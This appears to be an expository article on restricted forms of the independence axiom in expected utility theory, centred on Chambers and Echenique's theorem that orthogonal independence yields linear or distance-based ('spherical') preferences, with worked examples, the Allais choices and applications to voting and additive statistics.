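# Restricting the independence axiom: when orthogonal and other weaker forms still give expected utility

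## The independence axiom and the ways of restricting it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice between options with uncertain outcomes. It assigns a numerical utility to each outcome and ranks options by their average utility, weighted by probability. The theory rests on a few axioms about preferences. The most contested is the independence axiom, which requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when both are changed in the same way. Many people violate it in experiments, so economists have proposed weaker versions that apply to fewer changes. Some of these still imply expected utility, while others allow different preferences, often depending on the other axioms.

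### Lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of prizes with probabilities that sum to one. If the order of the prizes is fixed, a lottery can be written as just its probabilities, as in (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Two lotteries F and H combine into a mixture αF + (1−α)H, which gives F with probability α and H otherwise. Each prize's probability in the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities in F and H. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) gives an example in which mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) with weight 0.6 and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weight 0.4 produces (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

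For lotteries F and G, F ≽ G means that F is at least as good as G, F ≻ G that F is strictly better, and F ~ G that the chooser is indifferent between them. The theorem assumes that this ranking is a weak order, meaning that the chooser can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and that F ≽ G and G ≽ H together imply F ≽ H (transitivity). Many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement of rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, and most decision theorists ask only that a person with gaps in their preferences could fill them without violating the other conditions.

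Continuity requires that if some mixture of F and H is strictly better than G, then so is every mixture of F and H with nearly the same weights, and likewise for strictly worse. So when F ≻ G ≻ H, some mixture of F and H is exactly as good as G.

Full independence is the remaining assumption. For all lotteries F, G and H, and every α strictly between 0 and 1:

F ≽ G exactly when αF + (1−α)H ≽ αG + (1−α)H.

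By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a ranking of lotteries over finitely many prizes satisfies these conditions exactly when it ranks the lotteries by expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), for some utilities u(x₁), …, u(xₙ).

The proof assigns utility 1 to the best prize and 0 to the worst. The utility of a prize in between is the chance of the best prize, with the worst as the alternative, that the chooser finds exactly as good. For example, if the prizes are holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village, Rome might be as good as a 70% chance of Paris and otherwise the village. Independence then allows Rome to be replaced by this gamble inside any lottery. A lottery with a 50% chance of Paris, 30% of Rome and 20% of the village is therefore as good as a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 71% chance of Paris and otherwise the village. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best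 prize, which is its expected utility.

Li wrote the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But the axioms as printed hold only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries. Li's continuity axiom applies whenever F ≽ G ≽ H and F ≻ H, and it guarantees a mixture of F and H that is strictly better than G. When G equals F, some mixture of F and the worse lottery H must therefore be strictly better than F, which independence forbids. Requiring F ≻ G ≻ H, as the usual version does, removes the problem.

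Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the omission to the way von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. That only makes sense if swapping a lottery for an equally good one never affects the value of a mixture, so they assumed the axiom implicitly. Marschak and Nash first published it in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Friedman and Savage had claimed in 1948 that the expected utility theorem needed only two weaker conditions, roughly that a mixture is never better or worse than both of its parts, but in 1950 Samuelson persuaded Savage that these were not enough.

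The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If (1, 0.7, 0) represents the holiday preferences, so does (5, 3.8, 1), which multiplies each number by 4 and adds 1. The numbers measure willingness to trade chances of one prize against chances of another. The proof does not show that Rome gives 70% of the enjoyment of Paris. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that Savage warned against confusing this function with the older notion of utility in situations without risk, and that Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Allais, the theory's most prominent critic, disagreed with them.

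### Three prizes and the Allais choices

The lotteries over three prizes form a triangle. Each corner gives one prize for certain, and every other point is a lottery. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits the diagram to Marschak's 1950 paper. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, plots the chance of the worst prize, p₁, horizontally and the chance of the best, p₃, vertically, so the origin gives the middle prize for certain and better lotteries lie up and to the left.

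Full independence makes indifference curves straight and parallel. If F ~ G, mixing both with G shows that every point on the segment between them is as good as G, so the curve is straight. Mixing both with some H off the line gives two equally good lotteries that differ by α(F − G), so the segment joining them is parallel to the original one. The expected utility formula gives the same result. Points with expected utility k satisfy u₁p₁ + u₂(1 − p₁ − p₃) + u₃p₃ = k, a line whose slope, (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂), is the same for every k and fixes the ranking of every lottery in the triangle.

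Allais proposed choices that test this. The chooser picks between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The most common answers are A over B and D over C, but no utilities fit both preferences. Let u($0) = 0, u($5 million) = 1, and u($1 million) = v. Preferring A to B requires 0.10 > 0.11v, so v must be below 10/11, while preferring D to C requires v > 0.10 + 0.89v, so v must be above 10/11.

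Segal (2023), in *∀ or ∃ ?*, breaks the four lotteries into components to show where independence fails. Let F be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, and let G be $1 million for certain. Then A is 0.11F + 0.89($0) and B is 0.11G + 0.89($0), while C is 0.11F + 0.89($1 million) and D is 0.11G + 0.89($1 million). By independence, A ≻ B requires F ≻ G, and D ≻ C requires G ≻ F. So people reject the part of independence that says replacing one common component with another leaves the preference unchanged when the weight and the pair F, G are held fixed. In the triangle, the four lotteries form a parallelogram. The sides AB and CD both have slope 10, and the usual answers need indifference curves flatter than that near AB and steeper near CD, a pattern that Machina calls fanning out.

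The usual defence of independence is that the chooser gets H with probability 1 − α whatever they pick, so their pick matters only in the other case. In that case they are choosing between F and G, and should choose as they would if that were the only choice.

Savage gave the Allais answers when he first saw the problem, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Most people do not change their minds as he did. Machina cites three experiments, published between 1968 and 1974, in which subjects read written arguments for and against the expected-utility answer. None found a predominant net swing towards it. This weakens the idea that the violations are slips which people correct once someone explains them, though it does not refute the argument.

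### Adding in place of mixing

Several of the restricted axioms concern vectors, which the chooser changes by addition. For vectors x, y and z with the same number of entries, the additive version of independence is:

x ≽ y exactly when x + z ≽ y + z.

Chambers and Echenique (2019), in *Spherical Preferences*, describe the version of independence they study as similar in spirit to von Neumann-Morgenstern independence, but the unrestricted forms are equivalent, given a weak order and continuity.

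Full independence, which concerns mixing, also implies that adding z to both x and y preserves their ranking. Mixing x and y each half-and-half with y + z gives ½(x + y + z) and y + ½z. Mixing x + z and y + z each half-and-half with y gives the same two points. By full independence, x and y are ranked the same way as these two points, and so are x + z and y + z.

In the other direction, suppose x ≽ y and the line from y to x is divided into n equal steps. Each step is a shifted copy of the others, so by the additive axiom they are all improvements, all indifferent or all losses. They cannot be losses, since x is at least as good as y. The point k/n of the way from y to x is therefore at least as good as y, and continuity extends this to every fraction α, so αx + (1 − α)y ≽ y. Adding (1 − α)(H − y) to both sides then gives αx + (1 − α)H ≽ αy + (1 − α)H. Both arguments also work for lotteries,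 as long as the entries of z sum to zero and x + z and y + z are still lotteries.

The equivalence may not hold once z or H is restricted. Adding z moves both options the same distance in the same direction, while mixing with H moves each towards H and shortens the gap between them, so restricting z can give a quite different axiom from restricting H.

### Lotteries and acts

A vector can represent either a lottery, with probabilities as its entries, or a monetary act, with a payoff for each state of the world as its entries. The same formula means different things in the two settings, and papers do not always distinguish them.

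The act (100, 0) pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and (0, 100) pays $100 if it lands tails. As lotteries they are identical, so mixing their probabilities gives the same even chance of $100. Averaging their payoffs state by state gives (50, 50), a certain $50, because each act hedges the other.

Independence for lotteries makes the score linear in probabilities, but the utility of money can still be curved, which allows for risk aversion. Additive independence for monetary acts, with weak order and continuity, makes the score linear in the payoffs, a weighted sum u·x. If the ranking also respects monotonicity, so that an act that pays at least as much in every state is at least as good, the weights are non-negative. Unless the chooser is indifferent between all acts, the weights can then be rescaled into probabilities, so the chooser maximises expected money and has no aversion to risk.

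Someone with no initial wealth whose utility is the square root of wealth satisfies full independence on lotteries but violates the additive axiom on acts. Suppose acts pay off in two equally likely states. This person is indifferent between (100, 0) and (0, 100), but adding (0, 100) to both gives (100, 100) and (0, 200), and they prefer the first because its expected utility is 10 rather than about 7.1. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023), in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, avoid this problem by using outcomes that can themselves be mixed, such as lotteries. Linearity then holds in utility, so the utility of money can still be curved.

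Savage's sure-thing principle is another form of independence for acts, under which the choice between two acts should not depend on states where both give the same outcome. Fishburn and Wakker point out that with three or more states it yields only a sum V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), with a separate function for each state. Expected utility also requires each Vᵢ to be a probability times one common utility function. This requirement is met when the probabilities are known, the chooser cares only about the lottery an act produces, and events can be divided as finely as one likes.

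Orthogonality depends on the setting too. The inner product of two vectors x and y is the sum of the products of their matching entries, x·y = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. The length, or norm, of x is ‖x‖ = √(x·x). Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. For arrows on paper, this means they meet at a right angle.

Fishburn and Wakker also write the Allais choices as acts, which list the payoff in each state. With three states of probability 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and payoffs in millions of dollars, A is (0, 5, 0) and B is (0, 1, 1), so their difference is (0, 4, −1). Adding (1, 0, 0) to each gives C and D. This shift is orthogonal to the difference, because their inner product is 1×0 + 0×4 + 0×(−1) = 0. With the probabilities in the table, the difference between A and B is (0.01, −0.11, 0.10) and the shift is (−0.89, 0.89, 0). Their inner product is about −0.107, so the shift is not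 orthogonal. An axiom restricted to orthogonal shifts would therefore apply to the Allais choices when the entries are payoffs, but not when they are probabilities.

### What a restriction can limit

The full independence axiom applies to every mixture weight, every pair of options and every common component, and a weaker axiom can restrict any of these.

In 1953, Herstein and Milnor assumed independence for indifferent lotteries only at the weight α = ½. Segal uses a weaker condition: for each F ~ G and each H, some weight between 0 and 1, which may depend on the three lotteries, makes the mixture of F with H exactly as good as the mixture of G with H.

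Principi and colleagues limit the pair by requiring one of the two options to be a sure outcome. If an act X is as good as the outcome x, then αX + (1−α)C must be as good as αx + (1−α)C for every act C. When every act has a sure equivalent, this condition is as strong as full independence for indifferent acts. Two equally good acts share the same x, so both of their mixtures with C are as good as αx + (1−α)C and, by transitivity, as good as each other. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) limits the pair and the common component together, applying independence only where mixing leaves the chooser's reference point unchanged and moves no outcome between gains and losses.

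Most of the restrictions limit the common component. Betweenness keeps only the case where H is one of the two lotteries being compared, so a mixture of F and G must rank between them. Schmeidler's comonotonic independence applies to acts and allows C to be mixed in only if it never yields more in a state where the original act yields less, which minimizes hedging. Anticomonotonic independence, the version that Principi and colleagues study, allows only acts that vary in the opposite direction, which maximizes hedging. Orthogonal independence also limits the common component, but it adds the component instead of mixing it in. It requires that the ranking of x and y stay the same when any d orthogonal to x − y is added to both.

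## Orthogonal independence and the theorem on spherical preferences

Orthogonal independence covers far fewer shifts than the unrestricted additive axiom. When options x and y have three entries each, the shifts it covers form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to x − y. Chambers and Echenique nevertheless proved that it rules out almost as many rankings as the unrestricted axiom. A continuous weak order that satisfies it is either linear or ranks options by their distance from a fixed point. If more money is never worse, only the linear rankings remain, and the chooser maximises expected money.

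### The axiom with a status quo

In Chambers and Echenique's version, someone starts from a status quo w and compares two changes, x and y. A further change z is orthogonal to both of them (in symbols, z ⊥ x and z ⊥ y). For all such w, x, y and z, the axiom requires that

w + x ≽ w + y exactly when w + x + z ≽ w + y + z.

The shorter form given earlier has no status quo and allows any shift d that is orthogonal to x − y. This looks stronger, because d need not be orthogonal to x or to y. For example, let x = (1, 0, 0), y = (0, 2, 0) and d = (2, 1, 0). The inner product of d with x − y = (1, −2, 0) is 2 − 2 = 0, but its inner product with each of x and y is 2.

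The two forms are equivalent because the status quo can be any point. The short form follows from the long one when x itself is the status quo. Staying at x is then the change 0, and moving to y is the change y − x. Since d is orthogonal to both changes, the long form implies that x ≽ y exactly when x + d ≽ y + d. Conversely, if z is orthogonal to x and y, it is also orthogonal to x − y, which is the difference between w + x and w + y, so the short form applies to those two options with z as the shift.

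Chambers and Echenique compare the short form with separability, a condition Debreu studied in 1959. Separability means that entries two options share must not affect their ranking, and for acts it is the sure-thing principle. Changing a shared entry is an orthogonal shift, because the difference between the options is zero there, so orthogonal independence implies separability. Orthogonal independence is much more demanding, because it also requires separability to hold after any rotation of the axes.

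Someone who wants |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| to be as small as possible has separable preferences, because an entry shared by two vectors adds the same amount to both totals. This person strictly prefers (0, 0, 0), with a total of 0, to (1, 1, 0), with a total of 2. The vector (3, −3, 0) is orthogonal to the difference between them, and adding it to both gives (3, −3, 0) and (4, −2, 0). Both now have a total of 6, so the person is indifferent between them, which violates the orthogonal axiom.

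### The three kinds of spherical preference

Theorem 1 of *Spherical Preferences* concerns all vectors with n real entries, where n is at least three. A ranking of these vectors is a continuous weak order that satisfies orthogonal independence exactly when it has one of these forms:

- **Linear:** for some vector u, x ≽ y exactly when u·x ≥ u·y.
- **Ideal point:** for some point x\*, x ≽ y exactly when ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ‖y − x\*‖, so nearer is better.
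- **Worst point:** for some point x\*, x ≽ y exactly when ‖x − x\*‖ ≥ ‖y − x\*‖, so farther is better.

For someone who wants a new waste incinerator as far from home as possible, home is the worst point. The name "spherical" also fits linear preferences, because a flat indifference surface is the limit of larger and larger spheres.

One formula covers all three:

s(x) = c‖x‖² + v·x.

If c = 0, the score is linear. Otherwise, completing the square gives c‖x − x\*‖² plus a constant, where x\* = −v/(2c). The point x\* is the best point if c < 0 and the worst if c > 0.

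The formula also shows that orthogonal independence adds only one degree of freedom to the linear case, the curvature c. Multiplying c and v by the same positive number does not change the ranking, so each ranking other than complete indifference corresponds to one point on the unit sphere in n + 1 dimensions. Chambers and Echenique prove that nearby points give similar rankings. Unrestricted additivity allows only the linear preferences, which form the equator, where c = 0.

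### Why these scores satisfy the axiom

Expanding the square gives ‖x + d‖² = ‖x‖² + 2d·x + ‖d‖². The terms c‖d‖² and v·d appear in the scores of both x + d and y + d, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

s(x + d) − s(y + d) = s(x) − s(y) + 2c d·(x − y).

If d is orthogonal to x − y, the last term is zero. The gap between the two scores stays the same, and so does the ranking.

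Linear preferences satisfy the unrestricted axiom because the last term is zero for every d. If c is not zero, every shift that is not orthogonal to x − y changes the gap, and a large enough shift in the same direction or the opposite one reverses any strict preference between x and y.

The ideal point is the origin, and x = (1, 0, 0) and y = (0, 2, 0) as before. The chooser prefers x, which is 1 unit away, to y, which is 2 units away. The table shows how this preference is affected by adding the same shift to both points, for several shifts.

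| Shift d | d·(x − y) | Squared distance of x + d | Squared distance of y + d | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 | x |
| (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 26 | 29 | x + d |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 10 | 13 | x + d |
| (0, −2, 0) | 4 | 5 | 0 | y + d |

Both non-zero orthogonal shifts preserve the difference of 3 between the squared distances. The shift (0, −2, 0) moves y to the ideal point and x farther from it, so the ranking reverses.

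### From distance to expected money

When the vectors are monetary acts, an ideal point is a list of payoffs that the chooser prefers to every other list, including larger ones. Someone whose ideal point is (100, 100, 100) would rather have $100 for certain than $200 for certain. Someone whose worst point is (0, 0, 0) would rather lose $200 for certain than $100 for certain. Hardly anyone has such preferences, and a fairly weak condition excludes both cases.

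Corollary 2 says that the preference is linear if some change z never makes the chooser worse off, so that x + z ≽ x for every x. The printed statement omits the requirement that z be non-zero. The corollary is false without it, because z = 0 meets the condition for any preference.

For a non-zero z, the argument is short. Adding z to x changes the score by

2c x·z + c‖z‖² + v·z.

Only the first term depends on x. If c is not zero, moving x far enough in the direction of z or −z makes the whole expression negative. Adding z is then a loss at that x, which contradicts the assumption, so c must be zero. For example, with the ideal point at the origin, adding (1, 0, 0) is an improvement at (−5, 0, 0) but a loss at (5, 0, 0).

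Monotonicity provides a suitable z, since an extra dollar in one state can never make an act worse. As with the unrestricted axiom, the weights in v then rescale to probabilities. For example, weights of 2, 3 and 5 become probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and an act that pays $10 only in the second state is worth the same as $3 for certain. These probabilities are subjective because they come from the person's choices, and none of the axioms involves probability.

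The unrestricted independence axiom already makes the score linear, so monotonicity only fixes the signs of the weights. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) includes a theorem that derives this linearity without assuming completeness. Under orthogonal independence, monotonicity also has to eliminate the quadratic term.

Chambers and Echenique point out that a much weaker condition than the one in Corollary 2 would be enough, namely that no act is strictly better than all the acts near it, or strictly worse than all of them. Both parts are needed. Economists often assume only that a slightly better act is always available nearby. That rules out an ideal point but not a worst point, because moving directly away from a worst point always leads to a better act.

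The argument for c = 0 relies on acts with arbitrarily large gains and losses. Without them, the options might not include the acts at which z does harm.

### Risk aversion and the meaning of the entries

Chambers and Echenique describe the result for monetary acts as expected utility, or more precisely, risk-neutral subjective expected utility. Many risk-averse people follow expected utility theory but violate orthogonal independence.

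Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a person's utility for a payoff of m thousand dollars is −2^(−m). This is a standard risk-averse utility function, in which each extra thousand dollars adds half as much utility as the one before. Let x = (0, 0, 0) be no bet, and let y = (2, −1, 0) be a bet that wins $2,000 in the first state and loses $1,000 in the second. The utilities of x sum to −3 and those of y to −3.25, so the person declines the bet.

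Adding d = (1, 2, 0) to both gives x + d = (1, 2, 0) and y + d = (3, 1, 0). Because d is orthogonal to x − y = (−2, 1, 0), orthogonal independence requires the person to keep declining the bet. But the utilities of x + d sum to −1.75 and those of y + d to −1.625, so the person now takes it. The shift makes them $2,000 richer in the state where the bet loses, so the loss matters less to them. Their preferences satisfy monotonicity, the sure-thing principle and full independence for lotteries. Applied to money, then, orthogonal independence is partly a requirement of risk neutrality, which expected utility theory does not impose.

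De Finetti had already derived expected money from unrestricted additivity in 1931, as part of his argument for subjective probability. Principi and colleagues call additivity natural in finance but highly restrictive for individual choice, although they consider linear utility reasonable for moderate stakes. Both points apply to Chambers and Echenique's result, which may describe someone choosing between bets of a few dollars but fits the Allais choices badly. An expected-money maximiser would choose lottery C, worth $1.39 million on average, over a certain $1 million, but most people choose the certain $1 million.

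The conflict with risk aversion disappears if the entries are utilities, as in Principi and colleagues' setting. This requires a utility scale that does not depend on the choices between acts. Anscombe and Aumann supplied one in 1963. In their framework, an act yields a lottery with known probabilities in each state, and the chooser ranks these lotteries by expected utility. Each act then becomes a vector of utilities, one for each state, and the theorem applies to those vectors.

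When outcomes are measured in utilities, the example above no longer violates the axiom. The extra money raises the utilities of x by (0.5, 0.75, 0) and those of y by (0.125, 1.5, 0). These shifts differ, so the axiom places no requirement on the person's two choices. The zero and unit of utility don't matter, as long as they are the same in every state. The zero cancels out of x − y and of d, and changing the unit scales both equally, which leaves the angle between them unchanged.

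With entries of this kind, orthogonal independence, monotonicity, continuity and weak order together imply subjective expected utility with any attitude to risk. But the theorem applies only if every vector of real numbers is available, so utility must be unbounded both above and below. It would not apply to the utility function in the example, which never rises above zero.

The utility scale comes from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which assumes full independence for lotteries. The orthogonal axiom therefore replaces full independence only for choices between acts, where the probabilities of the states are unknown. Someone who doubts independence for lotteries has no reason to accept the utilities that this version starts from.

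The entries can also stand for the welfare of n people. Monotonicity then means that a change that leaves nobody worse off never makes the outcome worse for society. Under the same axioms, society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual welfare, which is a form of utilitarianism.

### Ideal points in voting

Ideal points are more plausible for policies than for money. Corollary 3 uses strict convexity to single out preferences with an ideal point. Strict convexity requires that if x ≽ y and the two options differ, their midpoint is strictly better than y. Linear preferences violate this because the midpoint between two equally good options is exactly as good as they are. Preferences with a worst point also violate it, because the midpoint between two points on a sphere around the worst point is closer to that point. The remaining preferences are called Euclidean, and political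 scientists use them in spatial models of voting. Each entry of an option is a position on one issue, and a voter prefers whichever proposal is closest to their ideal policy. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives an example with physical distance, in which each resident wants a shared facility built as near to them as possible. In the voting model, w is the current policy and x and y are proposed changes. If two bills differ only in their tax rates, orthogonal independence requires that adding the same increase in defence spending to both not change which one the voter prefers.

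Henry and Mourifié (2013), in *Euclidean revealed preferences*, tested the spatial model of voting on three national elections in the United States and strongly rejected it in every case. The model they rejected assumes that people vote for the ideologically closest candidate, so a voter who also cared about competence would contradict it even if their preferences over policies were spherical. Henry and Mourifié also estimated a version with "valence", a candidate's appeal apart from policy. Azrieli (2011), in *Axioms for Euclidean preferences with a valence dimension*, gives conditions under which voters' rankings of candidates fit such a model.

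Another criticism, which *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) attributes to Eguia, concerns the shape of the indifference curves and the separability that the model implies. Chambers and Echenique take the coordinates of each policy as given, whereas Eguia's *Foundations of spatial preferences* starts from objects with several attributes and finds conditions under which they can be placed in a space that fits the person's preferences. Depending on the conditions, utility in that space can be quadratic in distance or fall with city-block distance, the sum of the differences on each issue. City-block preferences failed the orthogonal axiom in the earlier example with (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

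### Later work

The *Journal of Economic Theory* published Chambers and Echenique's paper in 2020, and there has been little follow-up. The bibliographic database IDEAS lists one paper that cites it, by Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), *Monotone Additive Statistics*. They study rules that summarise a random payoff X by a single number Φ(X). A certain payoff has itself as its summary, and a payoff that is stochastically larger never has a smaller one. They ask what follows if Φ(X + Y) = Φ(X) + Φ(Y) holds for some pairs of payoffs:

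| Pairs for which Φ must be additive | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| All pairs | The expectation |
| Uncorrelated pairs, with finitely many states | The expectation |
| Independent pairs, for bounded payoffs | Weighted averages of K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[e^(aX)] over different values of a, including the expectation, minimum and maximum as limits |

The result for uncorrelated pairs follows from Chambers and Echenique's analysis. Two payoffs are uncorrelated when, after subtracting the mean from each, they are orthogonal under the inner product that weights each state by its probability. Requiring additivity for uncorrelated pairs is stronger than requiring it for independent pairs, because independent payoffs are always uncorrelated but uncorrelated payoffs may not be independent.

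For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². They are uncorrelated, although X determines Y. With a = 1, K_a(X) is about 0.31 and K_a(Y) about 0.76, which add up to 1.07, but K_a(X + Y) is about 1.14. K_a is additive for independent payoffs because the expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations, and that step fails here.

Variance is additive for uncorrelated payoffs, so a rule such as the mean minus 0.01 times the variance would pass the additivity test, but it violates monotonicity. A ticket that pays $1,000 with 50% probability, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of 500 and a variance of 250,000. The rule values it at 500 − 2,500 = −2,000, which is worse than nothing, although the ticket cannot lose money. As in Corollary 2, the quadratic term eventually outweighs the linear one.

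Mean-variance rules are still possible under a different kind of monotonicity. In *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, Whitmeyer (2026) also assumes additivity for independent risks, but requires only that spreading out a payoff without changing its mean never raise its value. If all risks have finite variance and a sure amount is valued at that amount, a risk's value must be its mean minus c times its variance, for some constant c ≥ 0.

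This related result concerns statistical independence rather than orthogonality, but it also leaves one linear and one quadratic term. The quadratic term disappears if the options include all risks with a finite mean, some of which have infinite variance. Replacing the most extreme outcomes of an infinite-variance risk with their average gives a bounded risk that is less spread out. As fewer outcomes are replaced, the variance of the bounded risk grows without limit, so if c were positive, its value would fall without limit. The original risk is more spread out than all of these bounded risks, so its value could be no higher than any of theirs, and no real number is that low.

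## Why orthogonality leaves one linear and one quadratic term

Expanding a square was enough to show that every spherical preference satisfies orthogonal independence. The harder half of Chambers and Echenique's theorem is that no other continuous weak order does. The proof has two stages. The first turns the ranking into a numerical score u for which

u(x + y) = u(x) + u(y) whenever x and y are orthogonal.

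The second stage is to solve this equation, which gives u(x) = c‖x‖² + v·x. Mathematicians had published the solution decades earlier, so only the first stage of the proof is new.

### From a ranking to an additive score

An orthonormal basis is a set of n mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1. It works like a rotated set of axes, and the coordinate of x along a basis vector f is the inner product x·f. Orthogonal independence makes the ranking separable in every such basis (see the comparison with separability), so coordinates that two options share never affect how the two are ranked.

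A coordinate is essential if changing it alone sometimes makes an option better or worse. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that if at least three coordinates are essential, a continuous weak order is separable exactly when it has a continuous additive score, u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ). With only two essential coordinates, the theorem also needs the Thomsen condition. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a general version of the theorem.

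Two coordinates are not enough because separability then demands very little. Any score that increases in both x₁ and x₂ satisfies it, since the other coordinate alone decides between two options that share one. Take the score x₁ + x₂ + min(x₁, x₂). It makes (1, 1) as good as (0, 3), with 3 each, and (0, 4) as good as (2, 1), with 4 each. If an additive score represented this ranking, then

u₁(1) + u₂(1) = u₁(0) + u₂(3) and u₁(0) + u₂(4) = u₁(2) + u₂(1).

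Adding the two equations and cancelling gives u₁(1) + u₂(4) = u₁(2) + u₂(3). Then (1, 4) would have to be as good as (2, 3), but their scores are 6 and 7.

A third coordinate rules this out. Suppose the same two indifferences hold when the third coordinate is 0, and that raising it to r exactly makes up for lowering the first coordinate from 1 to 0. By separability, this trade is fair whatever the second coordinate is. So (1, 1, 0) is as good as (0, 1, r). It is also as good as (0, 3, 0), which means that r makes up for lowering the second coordinate from 3 to 1 as well. It follows that

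(1, 4, 0) ~ (0, 4, r) ~ (2, 1, r) ~ (2, 3, 0).

The first and last steps use the two fair trades. The middle step takes the indifference between (0, 4, 0) and (2, 1, 0) and changes the shared third coordinate from 0 to r. The score is additive because the third coordinate is a common measure for changes in the other two.

Debreu based his proof on Thomsen's theorem about three families of lines in a plane, which here are the horizontal lines, the vertical lines and the indifference curves. An additive score exists if stretching the axes can turn the indifference curves into parallel straight lines. The stretched coordinates are then u₁(x₁) and u₂(x₂).

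The example with the minimum is a problem for this method of proof, but it violates orthogonal independence, so it is not a counterexample to the spherical theorem in two dimensions. The options (1, 1) and (0, 3) are equally good, and their difference, (1, −2), is orthogonal to (2, 1). Adding (2, 1) to each gives (3, 2) and (2, 4), which score 7 and 8.

### Directions that do not affect preference

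Debreu's theorem may not apply if moving in some direction never makes an option better or worse for the chooser. Chambers and Echenique show that the ranking is linear in that case.

Suppose the chooser ignores the third entry and prefers x = (1, 0, 0) to y = (0, 2, 0). The shift z = (0, −2, 0) is not orthogonal to x − y, since their inner product is 4, so the axiom does not apply directly. But y is as good as (0, 2, 4), and the shift (0, −2, 1) is orthogonal to (1, 0, 0) − (0, 2, 4) = (1, −2, −4). Adding this shift to both options preserves the preference, so (1, −2, 1) is better than (0, 0, 5). Since the chooser ignores the third entry, x + z is better than y + z.

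This works for any z that leaves the ignored entry unchanged. Adding z·(x − y) to that entry of y doesn't affect how y ranks, and adding 1 to the same entry of the shift then makes the shift orthogonal to the new difference. Unrestricted additive independence therefore holds, and with continuity it makes the ranking linear. Adding the same z to x and y reversed the preference between them in the earlier example with an ideal point at the origin, where all three entries mattered.

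### One score for every basis

If every direction matters, Debreu's theorem gives an additive score for each orthonormal basis. An additive score for the original axes alone would not be enough. For example, x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³ is additive along those axes, but the orthogonal vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) have scores of 2 and 0, while their sum, (2, 0, 0), has a score of 8 instead of 2.

The scores for different bases might also be different functions, because any increasing transformation of a score represents the same ranking. Chambers and Echenique show that a single score works for all of these bases. They start in three dimensions with a basis f₁, f₂, f₃ and an additive score u whose three terms are each zero at zero. Keeping f₁ fixed and rotating the other two vectors in their plane gives a new basis with its own additive score v. Both u and v are the sum of a function of the coordinate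 along f₁ and a function of the position in the plane. Two such sums that represent the same ranking can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, by a standard result in measurement theory. After adjusting for these, v equals u, so u is additive in the new basis too.

Three such rotations are enough to align the axes with any orthogonal x and y. After the first, x lies in the plane of two axes. The second turns one of those axes until it lies along x. The third keeps that axis fixed and turns the other two until one lies along y. In the final basis, x and y each have only one non-zero coordinate, so u(x + y) = u(x) + u(y).

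When there are more than three coordinates, Chambers and Echenique solve the equation for three at a time. The solutions for triples that share coordinates must agree on those coordinates, so c is the same for every triple.

### Solving the equation

The solution below follows *On orthogonally additive mappings* (Rätz, 1985). It needs only two dimensions, but one is not enough. In one dimension, two numbers are orthogonal only if one of them is zero, so the equation requires only that u(0) = 0.

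Any function u is the sum of an even part, g(x) = ½(u(x) + u(−x)), and an odd part, h(x) = ½(u(x) − u(−x)). Changing the sign of x leaves g(x) the same and reverses the sign of h(x). If x and y are orthogonal, so are −x and −y, so both parts satisfy the same equation as u.

**The even part.** Let p and q have equal length. Then p + q and p − q are orthogonal, because (p + q)·(p − q) = ‖p‖² − ‖q‖² = 0. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 0) both have length 5, and their sum (8, 4, 0) is orthogonal to their difference (−2, 4, 0). Let a be half the sum and b half the difference, so that p = a + b and q = a − b. Then

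g(p) = g(a) + g(b) and g(q) = g(a) + g(−b).

These are equal because g is even. The value of g therefore depends only on length, and g(x) = L(‖x‖²) for some function L.

Let x and y be orthogonal, with squared lengths s and t. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of x + y is s + t, so L(s + t) = L(s) + L(t). It follows that L(2) = 2L(1), L(½) = ½L(1), and more generally L(s) = sL(1) for every positive fraction s. Continuity extends this to all other positive numbers. The even part is therefore c‖x‖², where c = L(1). Other powers of length are not additive over orthogonal vectors. For example, if the score were ‖x‖⁴, two orthogonal vectors of length 1 would each score 1, but their sum would score 4 instead of 2.

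**The odd part.** The aim is to show that h(sx + tx) = h(sx) + h(tx) for positive s and t, although sx and tx point in the same direction. The solution is to add a sideways step and then take it back. Choose y orthogonal to x with ‖y‖² = st‖x‖². Then sx + y and tx − y are orthogonal, because

(sx + y)·(tx − y) = st‖x‖² − ‖y‖² = 0.

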